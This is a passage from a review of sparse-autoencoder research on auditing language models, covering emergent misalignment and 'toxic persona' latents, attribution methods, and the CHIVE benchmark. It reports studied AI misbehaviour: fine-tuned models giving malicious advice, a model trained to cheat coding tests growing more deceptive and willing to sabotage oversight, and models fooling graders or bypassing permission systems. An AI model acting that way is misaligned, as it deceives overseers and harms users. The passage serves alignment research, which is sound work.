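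Their most relevant result for auditing concerns Tulu 3, an open model. In a sample of its training data, the SAE linked certain mathematical prompts with latents about hope in the replies. The cause was the phrase "I hope it is correct", and tests confirmed that Tulu 3 had learned to produce it in response to similar prompts, including some about coding. The language-model baseline did not find this link. The SAE did reveal an unexpected behavior, but it was harmless, and a simple count of repeated phrases might have found it too.

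The SAE method's advantage in comparing models shrank when Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) improved the language-model method in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. They gave both methods replies to 1,000 real user prompts and tested the resulting hypotheses on 500 others. The two methods were similarly accurate across three pairs of models. On a model trained to give risky financial advice, both detected the harmful advice, but only the language-model method detected that replies had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68. The SAE was better at finding small details such as particular symbols, while the language model described behaviour in more general terms. Kempf and colleagues didn't compare costs, so SAEs may still be cheaper for large collections of text.

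Nanda co-authored both studies and the two probing studies, so these results don't come from independent groups, but his involvement makes it harder to attribute the negative results to hostility to SAEs.

Both discovery studies also used an SAE only to analyze text that other models had written. They didn't use it to examine the internals of the models under investigation, which is supposed to be its special advantage. In one of Kempf and colleagues' tests, neither method found that a version of Gemma 2 9B secretly assumed its user was female. The collected replies never stated this assumption, so no method that reads only those replies could have found it. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals plausibly would have revealed it.

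## Explaining misbehaviour that has already appeared

Researchers at OpenAI examined the internals of models with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated topics. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The OpenAI paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), reports the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ways to make money quickly.

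Nobody needed an SAE to notice this. The puzzle was why bad car advice should generalise to bank robbery.

### From a changed latent to a cause

Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, the version that exists before any chat training. They ran GPT-4o and its fine-tuned versions on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. For each latent i they computed

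Δ_i = (average z_i after fine-tuning) − (average z_i before fine-tuning)

and ranked the latents by this difference. A latent can become more active without affecting the behaviour, so they took the 1,000 latents that rose most and steered GPT-4o with each in turn. For the 40 with the strongest effect, they tried a range of steering strengths and kept the highest one that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. They ended up with ten latents. Adding any of the ten made GPT-4o misaligned to some degree, and subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment.

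The latent with the strongest effect ranked tenth by activation difference, so that ranking alone would not have singled it out. The researchers named it "toxic persona". In web text it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and in chat logs it activates on jailbreaks, especially those that tell the model to play a character without rules. When the researchers added this latent to ordinary GPT-4o's activations, the model answered in the style of a comic-book villain.

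Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned many characters from its original training text, including nasty ones, and that fine-tuning on bad advice amplifies a nasty character who would give that advice, along with the rest of that character's personality. In a further experiment that supports this, steering the original GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent made it better at predicting every bad-advice dataset and worse at predicting almost every good-advice one. Strengthening the latent therefore directly lowers the training loss on bad advice.

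### Prediction and repair

The toxic persona latent was active in every emergently misaligned model that Wang and colleagues examined, and the rise in its activation perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones. This is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because the researchers had picked the latent using many of the same models. The latent's activation also rose in some models that scored 0% for misalignment. It rose substantially when only 5% of the training data was bad, whereas misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. It also rose in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests, and other tests showed that this model had become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight.

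An auditor who monitored only the toxic persona latent would still miss some problems. After fine-tuning on human-written data, GPT-4o gave some malicious answers while the latent's activation stayed fairly low. Wang and colleagues think this is a different effect, because the malicious answers appeared together with incoherent ones.

The auditor would also need to know which latent to monitor. Wang and colleagues found theirs with prompts that were already known to expose the misbehaviour, so they repeated the ranking on samples of the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona latent ranked 58th, and the three main sarcasm latents ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd. An auditor who read the top 100 labels might well have become suspicious. But the steering step still requires a way to measure the misbehaviour, and the researchers say they don't know how an unsupervised version of it would perform.

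Repairing the models was easy and didn't require an SAE. A model misaligned by training on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time after further training on 120 examples of secure code. Training on 120 good answers to health questions instead brought the rate down to 0.5%. According to the paper's abstract, a few hundred benign samples are enough. But the SAE may have detected a difference between the two repairs. After the health training, the toxic persona latent's activation fell but didn't return to its original level, and this model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code.

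### OpenAI's follow-up work

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examines the latents whose activation fell most after fine-tuning on bad advice. The one that fell furthest, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona" latent, is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Adding it back brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models. Every other latent that could realign the models made their output less coherent.

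Many of the latents that were best at realigning models did little to misalign the original GPT-4o when subtracted. OpenAI infers that these latents protect against misalignment, whereas the toxic persona latent drives it. An auditor would have had trouble finding the assistant persona latent by searching labels, because its label for web text is "explanatory content".

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, address two limits of the original method. Model diffing requires two closely related models, only one of which misbehaves. It can also miss the latents that matter most, because the largest changes in activation needn't cause the behaviour. Their alternative works on a single model and estimates how much each latent contributed to a particular reply:

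δ_i = −(g · d_i) × ((a − ā) · d_i)

Here a is the activation vector at one token of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and d_i is the latent's direction. The gradient g measures how a small change in the activations would affect the loss on the reply. The loss is lower when the model gives the reply a higher probability. In the toy example from the beginning, a · d_i = 2.1 for the flattery direction. If ā · d_i is 0.1 and g · d_i is −0.5, then δ_i = 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.0. Resetting flattery to its usual level would therefore raise the loss by about 1.0, making the reply less likely. The estimate is accurate only if the gradient stays roughly constant as flattery moves from 2.1 to 0.1.

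The researchers compute δ_i for a bad reply and a good reply to the same prompt, then average the difference over many pairs. They used 35 pairs from a model with emergent misalignment and 148 from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. In both cases, more of the top 100 latents ranked by this average changed the behaviour under steering than of the top 100 ranked by activation difference. The same latent ranked first in both cases. It responds to provocative political writing, and adding it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%.

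With attribution, an auditor no longer needs a second model, but still needs examples of the bad behaviour. The formula uses only the SAE's directions, not its encoder, so another set of labelled directions could replace the SAE. Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared the latents chosen by attribution against random latents and against those chosen by the older ranking. All of these came from the same SAE, so the comparison didn't test whether an SAE is the best source of directions.

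### Replication in open-weight models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good answers in the same subject, to cancel out changes due to the subject. Most of the 200 latents that rose most had no obvious connection to alignment. The researchers used the labels to pick about 30 candidates per model, mostly for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and similar themes.

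About 20% of the candidates induced misalignment when added. The researchers also steered three of the models with random latents from the same top 200. These produced coherent misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 2.2–4.6% for the latents chosen by label. So the labels helped narrow the search, even though most of the chosen latents didn't induce misalignment. A latent's position in the activation ranking didn't predict its effect, which supports Dupre la Tour and Mossing's criticism.

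The strongest latent, in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, whereas fine-tuning produced at most 35% in any of the models. This shows that the latent can cause misalignment, but leaves open whether it was responsible in the fine-tuned model. Subtracting a latent is a better test of that, and the results were mixed. Subtracting one Gemma 2 latent brought misalignment close to 1% in all three subjects, but the latents that best induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to reverse it across subjects.

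Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text that activates the causal latents, and found recurring stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. An auditor tracing misbehaviour to its training data could therefore be misled, because the text that best activates a latent may not be the kind of text that produces the behaviour.

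### Whether the explanation needed an SAE

Wang and colleagues became more optimistic about SAEs in the same year that Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered its expectations because of its probing results. Wang and colleagues had the impression that SAEs helped them make progress faster than simpler ways of working with activations, but they did not measure this. They also report that Soligo and colleagues (2025) did not need an SAE to find a direction that controls emergent misalignment. Soligo and colleagues subtracted a model's average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones. Adding this direction made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it made many different misaligned models more aligned.

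An investigator could also have formed the persona hypothesis without an SAE, because reasoning models that OpenAI had rewarded for bad answers sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their visible reasoning. The SAE's clearer advantage is that it distinguishes several personas without anyone naming them beforehand. For example, models trained on obviously bad advice had a more active latent for sarcasm in fiction than models trained on subtly bad advice, and they also gave more satirical or absurd answers.

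Kempf and colleagues' comparison included another case of emergent misalignment, a model trained on risky financial advice. The language-model method detected the model's harmful advice without an SAE. The harmful-advice hypothesis applied to only 3.4% of ordinary prompts but identified the right model every time. The comparison didn't test OpenAI's approach of examining the model's own activations and steering them.

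OpenAI's case was also favourable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They already knew about the misbehaviour, and a grader could detect it easily. A brief, narrow round of fine-tuning had caused it, so the misaligned latents were likely to be among the most prominent changes. The relevant latents might be harder to pick out after ordinary post-training, which is longer and changes much more.

### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

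In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of behaviour that nobody had planted. Their pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), samples 30 replies to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and has Claude Opus 4.6 flag odd behaviour. An agent then edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the output range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 replies. After the agent renamed the parameters to a and b, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently caused it.

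These experiments supply questions with known answers. A second agent, the predictor, sees the transcript and a proposed edit, and estimates the probability that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. In the true cases, the edit had changed the measured rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and in the false cases by at most 15. The false cases were hard to dismiss because the investigating agent had thought each edit worth trying.

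The predictor worked either from the transcript alone or with up to five calls to one of three tools that read the model's activations:

- The SAE tool lists the 15 most active latents, with their labels, at up to 32 tokens per call.
- The activation oracle, a kind of tool also used in AuditBench, answers whatever the predictor asks about the activations on a chosen stretch of the transcript.
- A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) writes a free-form description of the activation at a single token, again for up to 32 tokens per call.

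The table gives AUROC scores on 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B, for three different predictors.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |

No tool beat reading the transcript, and the SAE and the NLA made Gemini perform considerably worse. Karvonen and colleagues tried to overturn this result. Varying the number of calls from two to ten and the number of tokens per call from 16 to 64 never raised the score by more than 0.004. They also found no uplift when they revised the prompts by hand or had Claude Fable 5 optimise them overnight. Nor did they find any when they repeated the test on Qwen3-8B, with and without visible reasoning, and on all 4,433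 Gemma claims before quality filtering.

The researchers have no obvious bias against such tools, since Karvonen led the work on activation oracles and his three co-authors helped develop the NLA.

### Why the tools didn't help

The tools did affect the predictor's answers. With the SAE, it changed its answer on 13% of the claims where the edit mattered and 8% of those where it didn't. Most of the changes were towards predicting no effect, which made it more accurate on the false claims and less accurate on the true ones.

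Karvonen and colleagues think the main problem is that the tools describe what is present in the activations but rarely identify causes. They checked this on the NLA, whose output is easier to interpret than a list of latents. Among 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour, the NLA's descriptions explicitly identified the cause in only three. Weaker hints were common but added almost nothing to what the predictor could get from the transcript. SAE labels are even less likely to identify a cause, because each describes one latent on its own.

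Some NLA outputs were misleading. In one case, a user asked what goals streamers set, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The NLA described Gemma as listing famous streamers, and "xqc" is one. The predictor, which had answered correctly without the NLA, then wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

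If such tools are meant to suggest explanations rather than judge them, one can test whether a language model suggests the same explanations without them. Karvonen and colleagues did this for four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 only a description of each behaviour, and the models named the cause within three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. This would also be a good test for SAEs. In OpenAI's study, for example, one could measure how often a language model proposes a toxic persona after reading only the bad answers.

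### Reading versus intervening

CHIVE and the OpenAI studies test different uses of an SAE. OpenAI's researchers changed latents and observed the effects, which gave them causal evidence. CHIVE's predictors could only read activations, because steering the model or editing the prompt would have nearly amounted to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. OpenAI was also looking for something that training had changed inside the model, while the causes in CHIVE are usually words in the prompt, which the predictor can already see.

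That difference may also explain why reading activations can work better on models with planted behaviours, where an auditor can flag an active concept that is absent from the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues say that all three kinds of tool had helped in earlier auditing games, though the SAE tool gave little benefit in AuditBench.

An auditor has little reason to use an SAE for behaviours as simple as those in CHIVE, because a full investigation with prompt edits costs about $1–2 and measures the causes directly. SAEs would be most valuable where no prompt edit can isolate the cause, for instance in finding out whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test.

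### Interpretability in system cards

Anthropic uses these tools for such questions in its system cards, the reports it publishes on new models. Karvonen and colleagues cite the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026), where Anthropic applied interpretability tools to a model's unvoiced suspicions of being tested, its reasoning about its grader, and its unexpressed negative emotions. Nobody knows the right answers in these cases, so Anthropic hedges most of the examples in the cards.

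In a blog post on the CHIVE results, Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons why those results may not apply to system cards. Most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple mistakes or odd choices, whereas system cards cover more sophisticated conduct, such as writing code to fool a grader, which may have a clearer representation in the activations. Investigators can also focus on cases where a tool returns something unusually specific or surprising. And system cards often include claims about what a model believed, such as that it knew it was concealing something, without claiming that the belief caused its actions.

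The researchers point out that it is hard in practice to separate what a model believed from what caused its behaviour. If a card reports that a model considered its bypass of a permission system legitimate, that is reassuring only if the model would have refrained had it not thought so. They recommend testing such claims by changing the prompt or the activations where possible, and treating causal claims based on tool outputs as "suggestive evidence" until the tools do better on questions whose answers can be checked.

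They also say that most case studies in system cards don't compare the tool's findings with what someone could learn from the transcript, so readers usually can't tell how much the tool added. They suggest that future investigations state which evidence came from the transcript and which came only from the tool.
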